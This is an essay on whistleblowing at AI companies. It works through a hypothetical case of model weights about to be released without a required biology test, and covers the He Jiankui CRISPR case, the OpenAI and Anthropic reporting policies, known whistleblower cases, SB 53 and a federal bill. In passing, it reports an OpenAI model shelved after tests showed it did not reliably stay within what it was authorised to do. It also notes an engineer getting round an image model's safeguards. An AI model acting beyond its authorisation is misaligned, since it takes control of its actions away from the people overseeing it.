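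William Hurlbut, a Stanford bioethicist, spent many hours with He Jiankui in 2017 and 2018 and says he tried to slow him down. Mark DeWitt of the University of California, Berkeley, says he tried to dissuade him. Michael Deem of Rice University, who had supervised He Jiankui's doctorate, attended a meeting at which couples discussed joining the trial. Williams, in *The US Scientists Who Knew About CRISPRed Babies*, notes a later report by the news site STAT that Deem regularly received data about the trial's subjects. Deem denies this through his lawyers.

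### Why nobody alerted an authority

GMWatch's *Some US researchers knew of scientist's plan to implant edited embryos* (2019) reproduces a New York Times article in which Porteus explains that he thought he had succeeded and didn't know where to report a scientist in China. Hurlbut says in the article that by October 2018 he was convinced there had been either an implantation or a birth. He saw no moral obligation to raise it and no practical benefit in doing so, because it was "a fait accompli". Porteus, Hurlbut and DeWitt all noted that He Jiankui had spoken to them in confidence, as scientists often do about unfinished work.

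Quake relied on the ethics committee. "I'm thinking it's their responsibility to manage this," he told The New York Times. He also looked for a second opinion of sorts. In April he forwarded the news of the pregnancy to a senior gene-editing expert, and in October he told another prominent scientist about the birth. Neither seemed shocked, which he took as a sign that there was nothing to report, and neither had any more authority over the experiment than he did. So the law professor Henry Greely was not quite right when he wrote in *How Should Science Respond to CRISPR'd Babies?* (2019) that none of the scientists who knew had told anyone.

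Quake's reliance on the committee looks worse in hindsight. The hospital later said that its ethics committee had never met about the project and that it suspected someone had forged the signatures. Chinese investigators also accused He Jiankui of forging ethics documents, though Cohen points out that they released no proof. Quake may have deferred to a review that never took place. He might have found that out by phoning the hospital, without having to accuse anyone.

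Mello's email suggests that he didn't want to know more. That kept him out of the project, but it also meant that another informed critic stopped following it.

The president of He Jiankui's university wrote to Stanford accusing Quake of guiding the experiment, which Quake denied. Stanford appointed one of its professors and an outside investigator to look into its researchers' contacts with He Jiankui. Scientific American's *Stanford Clears Three Faculty Members of “CRISPR Babies” Involvement* identifies the researchers as Hurlbut, Porteus and Quake. According to Stanford University's *Stanford statement on fact-finding review related to Dr. Jiankui He*, the reviewers concluded that the researchers took no part in the work and had no research, financial or organisational ties to it. They also found that the researchers had expressed serious concerns to him and, when he went ahead anyway,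 had urged him to follow proper scientific practice. Stanford's statement does not address whether any of them should have alerted someone, and the university released no details of the review.

### What the case suggests about emails and conversations

Quake says he made his strongest objection in person. In the emails he showed to The New York Times, most from 2017 and 2018, he offers good wishes and procedural advice but never tells He Jiankui to stop. The emails alone make him seem much less worried than he says he was. Mello did put his objection in writing, and reporters could obtain it because he worked for a public university.

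Porteus's mistake is easier to make. He had a long conversation with He Jiankui, who didn't argue back, and he took the silence for agreement. If he had ended by asking for a promise not to go ahead, and had then written to confirm the answer, he might have found out that He Jiankui wasn't persuaded.

Porteus has since said he wishes he had called others who might have been talking to He Jiankui, so that they could have responded as a group, and had emailed a senior Chinese ethicist while his visitor was still in the office. Porteus also told Xconomy that he could have described the situation to someone more senior without breaking the confidence. Bostrom and colleagues recommend this kind of consultation as a remedy for the unilateralist's curse. It could have helped here because each scientist knew a different part of the story, and several assumed that someone else was dealing with it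 or that nobody could.

Harsh criticism can also backfire. Feng Zhang, one of the inventors of CRISPR gene editing, sharply criticised He Jiankui's laboratory results when they met a few months before the birth, and He Jiankui did not mention implanting embryos. Zhang later wondered whether he would have learned more by being gentler.

Private objections may work more often than He Jiankui's case suggests. If a quiet conversation had stopped a similar experiment somewhere else, we would probably never have heard about it. He Jiankui was also unusually determined and stood to become famous, while most people about to publish a model have less at stake.

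Greely is largely convinced that scientists should have a duty to report dangerous or unethical research, but he doesn't think it would be easy to design one. Someone would have to decide how sure a scientist must be before reporting and who should receive the reports, some of which may come from jealous rivals. He also recognises that people despise a "snitch", and that a scientist who reports a colleague may lose collaborators or face a lawsuit. He suggests a body to receive reports and immunity for people who report in good faith. Porteus is less sure about a duty to tell, because he thinks science depends on people being able to confide in each other.

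The researcher in the ten-day example has an easier problem than Porteus did. The teammate works for the same company, which has a safety team and a written policy, so the researcher would have much less excuse for not knowing whom to tell. Some companies may also have an internal audit team that reports directly to the board. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, proposes that such a team could be a contact point for whistleblowers.

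### Does the colleague have to hear first?

Fairness is one reason to start with the teammate. A complaint to the safety team can harm the teammate's reputation even if it is baseless, and most people would want a chance to explain before a colleague reported them. The researcher may also be wrong, in which case a ten-minute conversation could save several people a week of work. The conversation could also turn the teammate into an ally, and a request for a delay from both of them would be hard for the manager to refuse.

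The argument against a conversation is that it warns the colleague. A teammate who fears a delay could publish the weights on day two instead of day ten. They could also alter the evidence, for example by rewriting the note that explains why the model isn't "significant". Nothing in the reporting suggests that Porteus's objection made He Jiankui hurry, but it did end their contact, so Porteus had no chance to find out what happened next.

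Suppose, as before, that there is a one-in-twenty chance that the model is dangerous. Suppose also that the teammate has a one-in-fifty chance of responding to a warning by publishing early. The conversation then has at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of leading to a catastrophe that the safety team would otherwise have prevented. That risk is large enough to matter, because an internal warning is already worthwhile at about that level of risk.

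The researcher can remove most of this risk by finding out who can publish the weights. If publication needs a second person's approval, or if the safety team can block it, the teammate can't do much with a day's notice and should hear first. If the teammate can publish alone, the researcher should ask someone with authority to make sure the release date doesn't move, then talk to the teammate within the hour. The researcher can make that request without accusing anyone, for example by saying, "Please make sure these weights don't go out before day ten, because I have a question about the biology test."

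The order should also change if the researcher has good reason to suspect bad faith. A teammate who has lied about a test or hidden a result has a weaker claim to advance notice, so the researcher should tell the safety team first. Disagreeing about the risk or being annoyed at the question isn't bad faith.

Most of the evidence is probably on company systems: the safety policy, the record of the manager's approval and the list of training data. Before the conversation, the researcher can note where these documents are and when someone last changed them. Copying them to a personal account would be a bad idea, because the discussion could shift from the test to whether the researcher leaked documents.

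### What to say on day one

The researcher could start by asking how the teammate decided that the model didn't need the biology test. The answer should show what the teammate means by calling the model "too small to matter". If the researcher is still worried, they should explain why and ask directly whether the teammate will delay releasing the weights until someone has run the test. The researcher should treat silence or "I'll think about it" as a no for now.

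That afternoon, the researcher can send a short email to the teammate alone. In outline, it might contain:

- **The claim.** "I'm worried that this model could give real help to someone trying to grow a dangerous virus. I don't know that it can, but I don't think we've checked."
- **The evidence.** The training data included a large collection of virology papers, the standard safety tests didn't measure practical help with viruses, and the safety policy calls for a biology test on "significant" models. If the teammate mentioned a reason for skipping the test, the email should state it fairly.
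- **The request.** "Could we run the biology test, or could you show me a result that makes it unnecessary? Please hold the weights until we have one or the other."
- **The date.** "Could you let me know by the end of tomorrow? If we can't settle it between us, I'll ask the safety team on day three, so that they have time to run the test."

Giving a reply date matters because senders and recipients of email often have different ideas about how soon a reply is due. Giurge (2021) studied this misunderstanding in non-urgent work emails sent outside working hours, and found that it shrinks when people state their expectations. Here the researcher needs a fast answer, and so has even more reason to tell the teammate when a reply is due.

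Telling the teammate what will happen on day three is fairer than going to the safety team without notice, though it may feel like a threat. By that day, the researcher should know whether the teammate can publish alone. The email should leave out anything that would help someone misuse the model, such as which papers worry the researcher most or how to get round its safeguards. It should also avoid words like "reckless" and guesses about motives, since the teammate may forward it to the manager.

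If the teammate refuses or doesn't answer by the end of day two, the researcher can forward the same email to the safety team and copy in the manager. That leaves a week for the test. If the teammate produces results that settle the question, the researcher should write back to say so and thank them, because otherwise the only written record will be an unanswered accusation.

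## What happens to a concern raised inside the company?

By day three of the ten-day example, the researcher has talked to the teammate, sent an email and, if that didn't settle the matter, forwarded the email to the safety team. A formal report creates a record and obliges someone to deal with it, and at some companies it can reach the board. Outsiders can't easily tell how well these reporting systems work, because most leading developers keep their rules private.

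### Which companies have published their rules

OpenAI was the first to publish its whistleblowing policy, in October 2024, a few months after the dispute over its exit agreements. It replaced the three-page policy with a 13-page one on 12 January 2026. In November 2025, Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that rates AI companies on safety, that its own policy was private. It published part of the policy that December.

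Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published their whistleblowing policies by 27 January 2026, according to *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI). AIWI is a Berlin non-profit that supports AI staff with safety concerns and campaigns for companies to publish these policies.

xAI has made some promises in its safety framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a commitment to let employees report breaches of the framework anonymously, "with protections from retaliation". It gives xAI 75% for its "speak-up culture", which seems generous for a few sentences that the same assessment calls light on detail. In July 2025 xAI told the Future of Life Institute that it kept the full policy private because it applied only to xAI employees. That is an odd reason, since most such policies are written mainly for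 a company's own staff.

Anthropic's published whistleblowing policy covers only suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing catastrophic risks from its models. Other misconduct falls under unpublished policies, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). So what staff can report through this channel changes whenever Anthropic rewrites its scaling policy, and the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July. AIWI credits Anthropic as the first company to publish its whistleblowing policy without pressure from regulators or a scandal, though a California law requiring large developers to run such a channel took effect two weeks later.

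| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects covered | Misconduct and AI safety concerns | Breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy |
| Anonymous reports | Yes, with messages in both directions | Yes, through an outside supplier's system |
| Response times | For misconduct, 2 business days to acknowledge and 30 days for an update; for AI safety concerns, none | AIWI mentions none |
| Who receives reports | The Compliance team | The Responsible Scaling Officer, or the president if the report is about that officer |
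| Former staff | Only where EU law requires it | Unclear |

### From intake to the board

OpenAI's policy covers employees, contractors and interns, who can take a safety concern to Compliance at any time or report it anonymously through the Integrity Line (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI promises that it has no access to data that would identify an anonymous reporter, though Compliance can ask the reporter questions through the system. The company still prefers that staff raise safety concerns in ordinary meetings, because judging them takes a lot of context.

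What happens next depends largely on whether Compliance classifies the report as misconduct or as an AI safety concern. Misconduct means breaking the law or company policy, including *intentional* breaches of OpenAI's rules on safe development and testing. An AI safety concern is any good-faith concern that the technology could harm customers or society. OpenAI's examples include gaps in the launch process and failure to follow its Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to Anthropic's scaling rules. The missing biology test would probably count as a safety concern, since the teammate seems to have read an ambiguous word generously rather than broken a rule on purpose.

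If Compliance treats a report as misconduct, OpenAI aims to acknowledge it within two business days. After a check for conflicts of interest, the report goes to an investigation team, which gathers documents and interviews the people involved. The investigators discuss their findings with human resources and agree on the outcome with the appropriate manager. If the allegations are serious, they may also notify the board's Audit Committee. The person who made the report should get an update within 30 days. In cases of retaliation or harassment, someone may ask that person 30 to 45 days after the investigation closes whether they have had any trouble.

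OpenAI handles AI safety concerns differently. Compliance and subject-matter experts review whether the right people are making the decision and have enough information, though OpenAI stresses that this is not a formal investigation. If so, the matter can end there. Otherwise, they may take it to senior leadership, an internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. Compliance tells an anonymous reporter when the review is over, but the policy sets no deadline. OpenAI warns that some employees won't be fully satisfied with the result, because people can disagree about safety in good faith.

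The policy does not pause a release during this review. Compliance can pass the concern upwards, but the policy gives it no power to order a delay. OpenAI announced in September 2024 that the Safety and Security Committee could delay a model's release until the company had addressed safety concerns, and Schuett notes that the board can overrule senior management under the Preparedness Framework. But the policy gives staff no direct route to the committee. AIWI points out that it also provides no appeal if Compliance decides not to pursue the matter.

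### The ten-day example against the clock

Suppose the researcher's company had OpenAI's policy and day one was a Monday. If the researcher filed a misconduct report on Wednesday, day three, the acknowledgement would be due on Friday and the 30-day update on day 33, more than three weeks after the teammate had published the weights. If the researcher waited until Friday to file, the acknowledgement might not arrive until the following Tuesday, the day before publication.

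The same report would have no deadline if Compliance treated it as an AI safety concern. AIWI praised OpenAI's new timelines for directly addressing its complaint that whistleblowers were left uninformed, but didn't mention that the timelines apply only to reports of misconduct.

The researcher therefore can't assume the process will move fast enough on its own. The first line of the report should give the publication date and explain that nobody can recall the weights afterwards, and the report should ask for a hold until someone has run the test. It should also say what information the decision-maker may have lacked, for example "The manager who approved this may not have known about the virology papers." If it says only "I think this model is dangerous," reviewers may conclude that the right people have already considered the danger. The researcher can write to the safety team and file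 with Compliance on the same day, and should also phone whoever controls publication.

Anonymity would help little here because the researcher has already raised the biology test with the teammate, who will easily guess who wrote the report. A named reporter can also answer questions within minutes, while an anonymous one may not check the system until the evening. Anonymity is more valuable when many people know about a problem and the reporter hasn't yet discussed it with anyone.

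The researcher should also file before resigning. OpenAI's policy mentions former employees only in its appendix for the European Union, so someone in California who quits may no longer have a formal channel. They would still have a duty of confidentiality, since OpenAI (2026) states in its announcement of the new policy that current and former employees may not reveal trade secrets, except in disclosures that the law protects.

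### How independent are the people who read the report?

Under OpenAI's older policy, reports went through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company in any dispute with the person who made the report. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* calls this a major conflict of interest. The National Whistleblower Center, an American non-profit, generally advises people to avoid internal channels, especially those run by company lawyers, because the lawyers have to act in the company's interest.

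OpenAI's 2026 policy gives Compliance the central role in handling concerns. AIWI had earlier sent OpenAI a critique of the previous version, and OpenAI replied that it was already revising the policy. AIWI's preliminary view was that the new policy at least partly addressed 8 of its 13 recommendations, but AIWI still couldn't tell how independent Compliance is of the legal team, human resources and the executives.

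At Anthropic, reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer. When the policy came out, this was Jared Kaplan, one of the company's founders. A founder isn't independent of management, but can probably get a release delayed faster than a compliance officer can. That speed may matter more than independence to the researcher, who has a week left, but the arrangement would be a poor one for someone who thinks the founders themselves are cutting corners. AIWI is more impressed by Anthropic's commitment to monitor how well the policy works through internal and external reviews. No other frontier developer had publicly made such a commitment, though Anthropic had not explained what it would measure.

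Both companies promise not to retaliate, but such promises may be hard to enforce. Most American technology workers are employed "at will", which means the company can generally dismiss them without giving a reason, and AIWI warns that a company policy usually doesn't change this. It recommends seeing an independent lawyer before escalating anything with high stakes. If the researcher sees one, they should do so on day one or two, and they shouldn't wait for the appointment before making a simple request to run the test.

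AIWI also cites figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. In 2021, 75% of the people behind successful SEC cases had first reported internally. Among documented cases of retaliation, the share was 95%. If most people start internally, most victims of retaliation will have done so too, so the 95% figure alone doesn't show that internal reporting is more dangerous. A manager also can't punish someone for a confidential tip that the manager never hears about. The gap might reflect a real extra risk, or the two figures may just describe different groups of people.

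### What AI company staff know about these channels

Survey evidence from people who work at these companies is scarce. In The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, AI podcast host Nathan Labenz summarised AIWI's survey of frontier company employees. Most respondents didn't know whether their company had an internal whistleblowing policy. About half weren't confident they could tell whether something they had seen was a serious cause for concern, and more than 90% couldn't name an organisation that supports whistleblowers. None were confident that regulators would understand their concerns and be able to act on them.

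Labenz gives these percentages without saying how many people answered. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, mentions 170 people in the same episode, but they were governance researchers and some insiders whom AIWI consulted while planning its work, so 170 isn't the sample size. Unanimous answers often come from small samples. People who answer a whistleblower charity's questionnaire may also trust their employers less than their colleagues do. Labenz donates to AIWI, and he was speaking before Anthropic published its policy and OpenAI rewrote its own.

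AIWI has since designed a larger survey with Coventry University, open to staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It covers what concerns they could raise and what stops them. AIWI promises a report, but it was still collecting answers in June 2026.

Nobody knows precisely how much AI staff trust these channels. The finding that most didn't know about a policy is still believable, because few people read a reporting policy before they need one. It takes ten minutes to find the policy and note who receives reports, and it's easier to find the time before a release date is set.

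### Two proposals from 2023

Two papers from 2023 suggest giving this job to people outside the management line.

Schuett proposes that employees take their concerns to the internal audit team. The idea comes from a model common in banking, in which business units manage their own risks, specialist teams such as compliance check them, and internal auditors tell the board whether both are doing their jobs. Schuett argues that the auditors' independence from management would make them a more trustworthy contact for an engineer whose research lead is threatening dismissal. They could also tell the board, whose members mostly work part-time, how reliable executives' reports about risk are.

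He accepts that auditors slow things down, that senior managers can capture them, and that the scheme depends on individuals who can recognise bad practice. That last condition is hard to meet, because an auditor who knows accounting may be able to establish that nobody ran the biology test but would need help to judge whether the omission mattered.

The other suggestion is an ethics board, either inside the company or under contract to it. In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) describe how such a board could take a whistleblower's case to the board of directors. It could also advise the whistleblower on finding a lawyer, or on leaking to the press or a government agency. Few companies seem likely to pay for that kind of advice. Schuett and colleagues think the role is promising but "could easily make things worse". They add that staff would have to trust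 the ethics board and know about its commitment to protect them, and that at least one member would need relevant experience.

The record of such boards is mixed. Google closed an AI advisory council one week after announcing it, following objections to some of its members. At Axon, which makes tasers, nine of the eleven ethics board members resigned when the company announced plans for taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting the board. But Schuett and colleagues credit a review committee at DeepMind with a key role in the release of AlphaFold, the company's system for predicting protein shapes.

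Neither idea has clearly been adopted as a channel for whistleblowers. In a 2024 revision of his paper, Schuett wrote that, judging from public information, frontier developers did not seem to have set up internal audit. Reports go to Compliance under OpenAI's policy and to an executive under Anthropic's. Some companies may give auditors or an ethics board this role in rules they haven't published. The nearest publicly known equivalent is OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which has the authority Schuett wants but learns of a concern only if someone else passes it on.

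### Four people who went over their managers' heads

The policies describe how a company should handle a concern, and the four well-known cases below give some idea of what happens in practice. In each case, the company disputes at least part of the story.

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of its directors, wrote a 52-page memo in the autumn of 2023 accusing Sam Altman of a pattern of lying. He sent it only to the independent directors, in a disappearing email. In a 2025 deposition in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, he explained that Altman would have found a way to make the discussions go away if he had known about them. The board dismissed Altman that November. Nearly all the staff, including Sutskever, then threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. Sutskever lost his board seat and left the company in May 2024. According to OpenAI's March 2024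 summary of a law firm's review, the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not worries about product safety, and Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote a memo arguing that the company was poorly protected against foreign spies stealing its model weights or research secrets. After a security incident, he shared it with some of the directors. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2024 that human resources then gave him a formal warning for going to the board. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. By his account, the stated reason was a leak, because he had sent a planning document to three outside researchers for comments. He says someone at the company also told him that the security memo was why he was fired and not just warned. OpenAI told The New York Times that his concerns had not led to his departure and that it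 disagreed with his description of its security. Labenz states as fact that OpenAI fired him for going to the board, but the public evidence doesn't establish that.

Shane Jones, a software engineer at Microsoft, found in late 2023 that he could get round the safeguards on the OpenAI model behind Microsoft's image generator, Copilot Designer. Microsoft referred him to OpenAI. He published an open letter asking OpenAI to withdraw the model, and says that Microsoft's lawyers told him to take the letter down. In March 2024 he wrote to Microsoft's board and to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, about the tool's violent and sexualised pictures. Microsoft replied that it had robust internal channels for such reports and encouraged employees to use them, and OpenAI said that his technique did not bypass its safety systems. *Stopping AI Harm Starts with Protecting Whistleblowers*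 (Cortese, Hong and Lin, 2025) repeats an allegation that Microsoft went on marketing the product without significant changes. According to AIWI, Microsoft never withdrew the product but has since updated some of the safety features.

In the most recent case, OpenAI dismissed a senior product-policy executive in January 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported the following month that she had opposed a planned "adult mode" that would allow erotic conversations in ChatGPT. OpenAI said it dismissed her because she had discriminated against a male colleague. She calls that accusation false, and the company denies that her departure was related to the concerns she had raised.

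Sutskever, the only one of the four with a seat on the board, got the fastest and most dramatic response, but the directors couldn't sustain their decision once the staff turned against it. Jones got the most modest result, some changes to the product, after going outside the company. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether it dismissed Aschenbrenner and the policy executive for objecting. A dismissal soon after a complaint looks suspicious, but people who complain can also break rules, and employers seldom publish their evidence.

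None of the four people was trying to stop the publication of weights that might help someone make a virus, so their cases are a rough guide to what the researcher could expect. The cases are also well known largely because they went badly. AIWI found that the whistleblowers in all six of the named technology cases it studied had tried internal channels first, but a sample of publicly known whistleblowers will leave out most people whose companies listened.

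### When OpenAI held back its own models

Safety testing can delay a release at a large company, and sometimes stop one. In July 2025 OpenAI was about to publish the weights of an open model when Sam Altman announced a delay for more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas. One reason he gave was that nobody can pull weights back once they are out. OpenAI published the weights on 5 August.

In September 2026 OpenAI went further and shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters (2026) in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

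Both decisions suggest that companies do not always give in to commercial pressure. They are weaker evidence about what happens to an employee who objects, because OpenAI said in 2025 that it needed more tests, and the 2026 report cites test results, not a complaint. By September 2026 OpenAI was also under unusual scrutiny because of the Hugging Face break-in. A company with less to fear from another incident might have released GPT-6.1 Astra anyway.

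The 2025 delay is the closer match to the researcher's situation in the ten-day example, because OpenAI held back the weights to run tests before anyone had shown that the model was dangerous. With GPT-6.1 Astra, the executives already had test results, while Aschenbrenner and the policy executive were asking executives to accept their judgement. The researcher also has only a judgement so far, but the company's own safety policy arguably calls for a test that could replace it with evidence. An executive can refuse to delay a release over one employee's worry, but will find it harder to explain later why the company published the weights without spending a few days on a test that its own policy seemed to require.

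## Which disclosures does the law protect?

A statute gives an employee firmer grounds for going to court than a company's promise not to retaliate does. But whistleblower statutes protect only disclosures that meet their conditions, and some do not cover even an email to a manager.

### Who speaks, what about, to whom and with what belief

Most of these statutes apply four tests, and a disclosure generally has to pass all of them.

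A disclosure is protected only if the law covers the person who makes it. Some statutes protect only employees, while others include contractors and former staff. According to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis from the legal think tank LawAI, frontier AI companies often rely on contractors for safety evaluations and red-teaming (trying to provoke a model into dangerous behaviour).

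The law protects a disclosure only if its subject qualifies. Many statutes cover only breaches of the law, while others also cover dangers to the public when nobody has broken a law. The ten-day example may be such a case.

The recipient has to be on the statute's list. Managers and government agencies usually are, and journalists usually aren't.

Finally, the person needs a good enough reason to believe what they report. The usual standard is "reasonable belief" or "reasonable cause to believe". Courts generally take this to mean that the person really believed it, and that a reasonable person with the same information could have believed it too. A researcher who had relied on the training data and the safety policy wouldn't lose protection just because the model later passed the biology test, but might never have been protected if they had relied on a rumour.

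Laws also differ in what the researcher has to believe. Some cover a risk of harm, while others require the harm or the breach to be likely. A researcher who thinks there is a one in twenty chance that the model is dangerous may be protected only by the first kind.

### California's general law and SB 53

California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, covers employees in every industry. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a METR guide for laboratory staff, quotes most of it. An employer may not retaliate against an employee for reporting a suspected breach of federal, state or local law to a government agency, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe the law was broken. The section doesn't protect contractors, or employees who report a danger that involves no breach of the law.

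SB 53, in force since January 2026, adds rules for frontier developers. It defines these as companies that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A "large" frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. In January 2026, LawAI counted only xAI and OpenAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one, though the list may well have grown since.

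SB 53 may help whistleblowers most by turning company promises into legal duties. A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and follow it, and Kodama and Chen note that each violation can cost up to $1 million. A large developer in California now breaks state law if it breaches its published framework, makes a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or fails to report a critical safety incident within 15 days. Section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports such a violation with reasonable cause.

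SB 53 also protects some warnings about conduct that may be lawful. Under its new section 1107.1, which FindLaw reproduces, a "covered employee" may report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety if the danger stems from what the law calls a catastrophic risk. The employee can report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or fix the problem.

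The definition of catastrophic risk, also on FindLaw, is demanding. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must do one of the following:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
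- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The threshold depends more on the size of the harm than on its probability. A one-in-twenty chance of a thousand deaths could qualify, but forty deaths could not, even if they were nearly certain. LawAI worries that employees will stay silent because they can't estimate such numbers for a new technology. It also points out that the definition excludes human-directed cyberattacks, however large.

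The definition also excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form. In the ten-day example, the teammate could argue that a model trained on published virology papers only repeats them. The researcher could reply that expert-level help means more than repeating papers, and that the missing test would have measured whether the model could provide such help.

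A large frontier developer must also run an internal channel through which covered employees can report these dangers anonymously. Each month, it must update the person who made the report on its investigation and the actions it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except for anyone a report accuses. The monthly updates partly make up for the missing deadline in OpenAI's policy on AI safety concerns, but they are too slow for someone who has only ten days to act.

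LawAI points out that employees need only good faith to use the anonymous channel, but need reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. An employee who reports an honest but poorly supported concern has used the channel correctly, yet may have no claim under the new section if the company identifies them and retaliates. SB 53 doesn't explicitly forbid the company from trying to identify them.

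If an employee sues and shows that the disclosure probably contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. A court can block the retaliation while the case continues, and must consider the chilling effect on colleagues when deciding whether to do so. If the employee wins, the company may have to pay their legal fees.

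Damages are less certain. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026), an opinion article by two lawyers at a firm that represents whistleblowers, criticizes SB 53 for not explicitly allowing compensation for lost earnings or distress. LawAI thinks a whistleblower could still recover damages under the existing Labor Code. The state's penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, a very small sum for a company with half a billion dollars in revenue.

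The lawyers also claim that SB 53 prohibits confidentiality agreements that stop employees from speaking publicly. The text only bars agreements that block reports to the listed recipients, who don't include journalists.

### The argument over "covered employees"

SB 53 defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments for narrowing eligibility and weakening safeguards critics had wanted. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* calls the definition "quite narrow".

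LawAI shares some of these complaints but thinks the definition probably covers most employees whose work relates to AI safety. Critical safety incidents include unauthorised access to model weights that causes a loss of property, so the definition might even cover everyone who works on information security. On a narrow reading, it would cover only the members of the safety team who deal with catastrophic risk. The courts may have to decide which reading is right. LawAI also sees a benefit in the limit, because the people covered are likely to be the best placed to judge the danger. Everyone else can still report breaches of SB 53 under section 1102.5.

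This reply is weakest when the danger is lawful and the company's framework doesn't mention it. An engineer who prepares training data may be the first to notice the virology papers, but can't be sure the law covers them as a whistleblower. They would do well to involve someone on the safety team early, because a colleague who is clearly covered can take the concern to the Attorney General with less risk.

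### The federal bill

No general federal law protects AI employees in the private sector who warn about a danger. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act may protect employees of publicly traded companies, but only if they report something like securities or shareholder fraud.

The main proposal is the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bill in the U.S. Congress numbered S.1792 in the Senate and H.R.3460 in the House. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with five senators from both parties. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors. Unlike SB 53, it sets no minimum for computing power or revenue.

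Researchers could report what they reasonably believe to be a breach of federal law involving AI, a security lapse that might let someone steal state-of-the-art AI, or "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. They could take these concerns to regulators, law enforcement, the Attorney General, members and committees of Congress, managers, and colleagues with authority to act.

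Someone who suffers retaliation would complain to the Secretary of Labor. If the Secretary made no final decision within 180 days, they could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. If they won, they would get their job back, double back pay, and compensation that includes legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or force the dispute into arbitration.

The phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the law that protects federal employees, and Sayidali and colleagues stress that courts have not read it to require a catastrophe. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), a federal appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. The researcher in the ten-day example would have a strong case on seriousness but a weaker one on likelihood, because no test result supports the one-in-twenty estimate. The case on timing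 may also be weaker, since any attack might be years away even though the release is in ten days.

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), who support the bill, list its gaps in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. They object most strongly to the words "failure to appropriately respond". An employee would have to show both that there was a danger and that the company's response was inadequate, and the company could cite almost any response in its defence. The researcher might also report too early under this wording, because on day three the safety team has only just received the email and its response is hard to call a failure.

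Gitau and colleagues also point out that the bill does not:

- cover breaches of state AI laws, such as SB 53
- clearly protect staff of outside evaluators who have no contract of their own with the developer
- stop an employer from withdrawing its support for a foreign employee's visa
- state whether double back pay includes unvested equity, which can be a large part of AI staff's pay
- forbid confidentiality agreements that scare people out of reporting, even though a court wouldn't enforce them
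- protect disclosures to the press or the public.

Three of its four authors also wrote the August 2026 article by Sayidali and colleagues, so the two pieces count as one opinion. But readers can easily verify the equity gap in the bill's text. The gap matters because equity makes up 44% to 57% of engineers' pay at Anthropic, according to self-reported figures that Gitau and colleagues cite.

In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. In late September Grassley tried to get the whistleblower bill itself through the Senate by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. The attempt evidently failed, because The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) described the bill as still pending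 on 5 November. KUNC's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work* (2026) reports that senators blocked several unrelated bills in this way just before the election campaign, so the failure is weak evidence of broad opposition.

If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, someone will have to introduce it again. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both chambers. The Senate's health and labour committee has jurisdiction over the bill, and the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* describes a letter from 22 groups urging the health and labour chairman to back it. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* reports that Bernie Sanders is expected to take over the health and labour committee.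 A reintroduced bill with sponsors in both parties could do well there.

Congress might also displace the state laws. A House package that began as a draft called the Great American AI Act would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to the office of one of its authors, cited in Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The draft has its own whistleblower protections, but it isn't clear what would happen to those in SB 53.

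### Trade secrets

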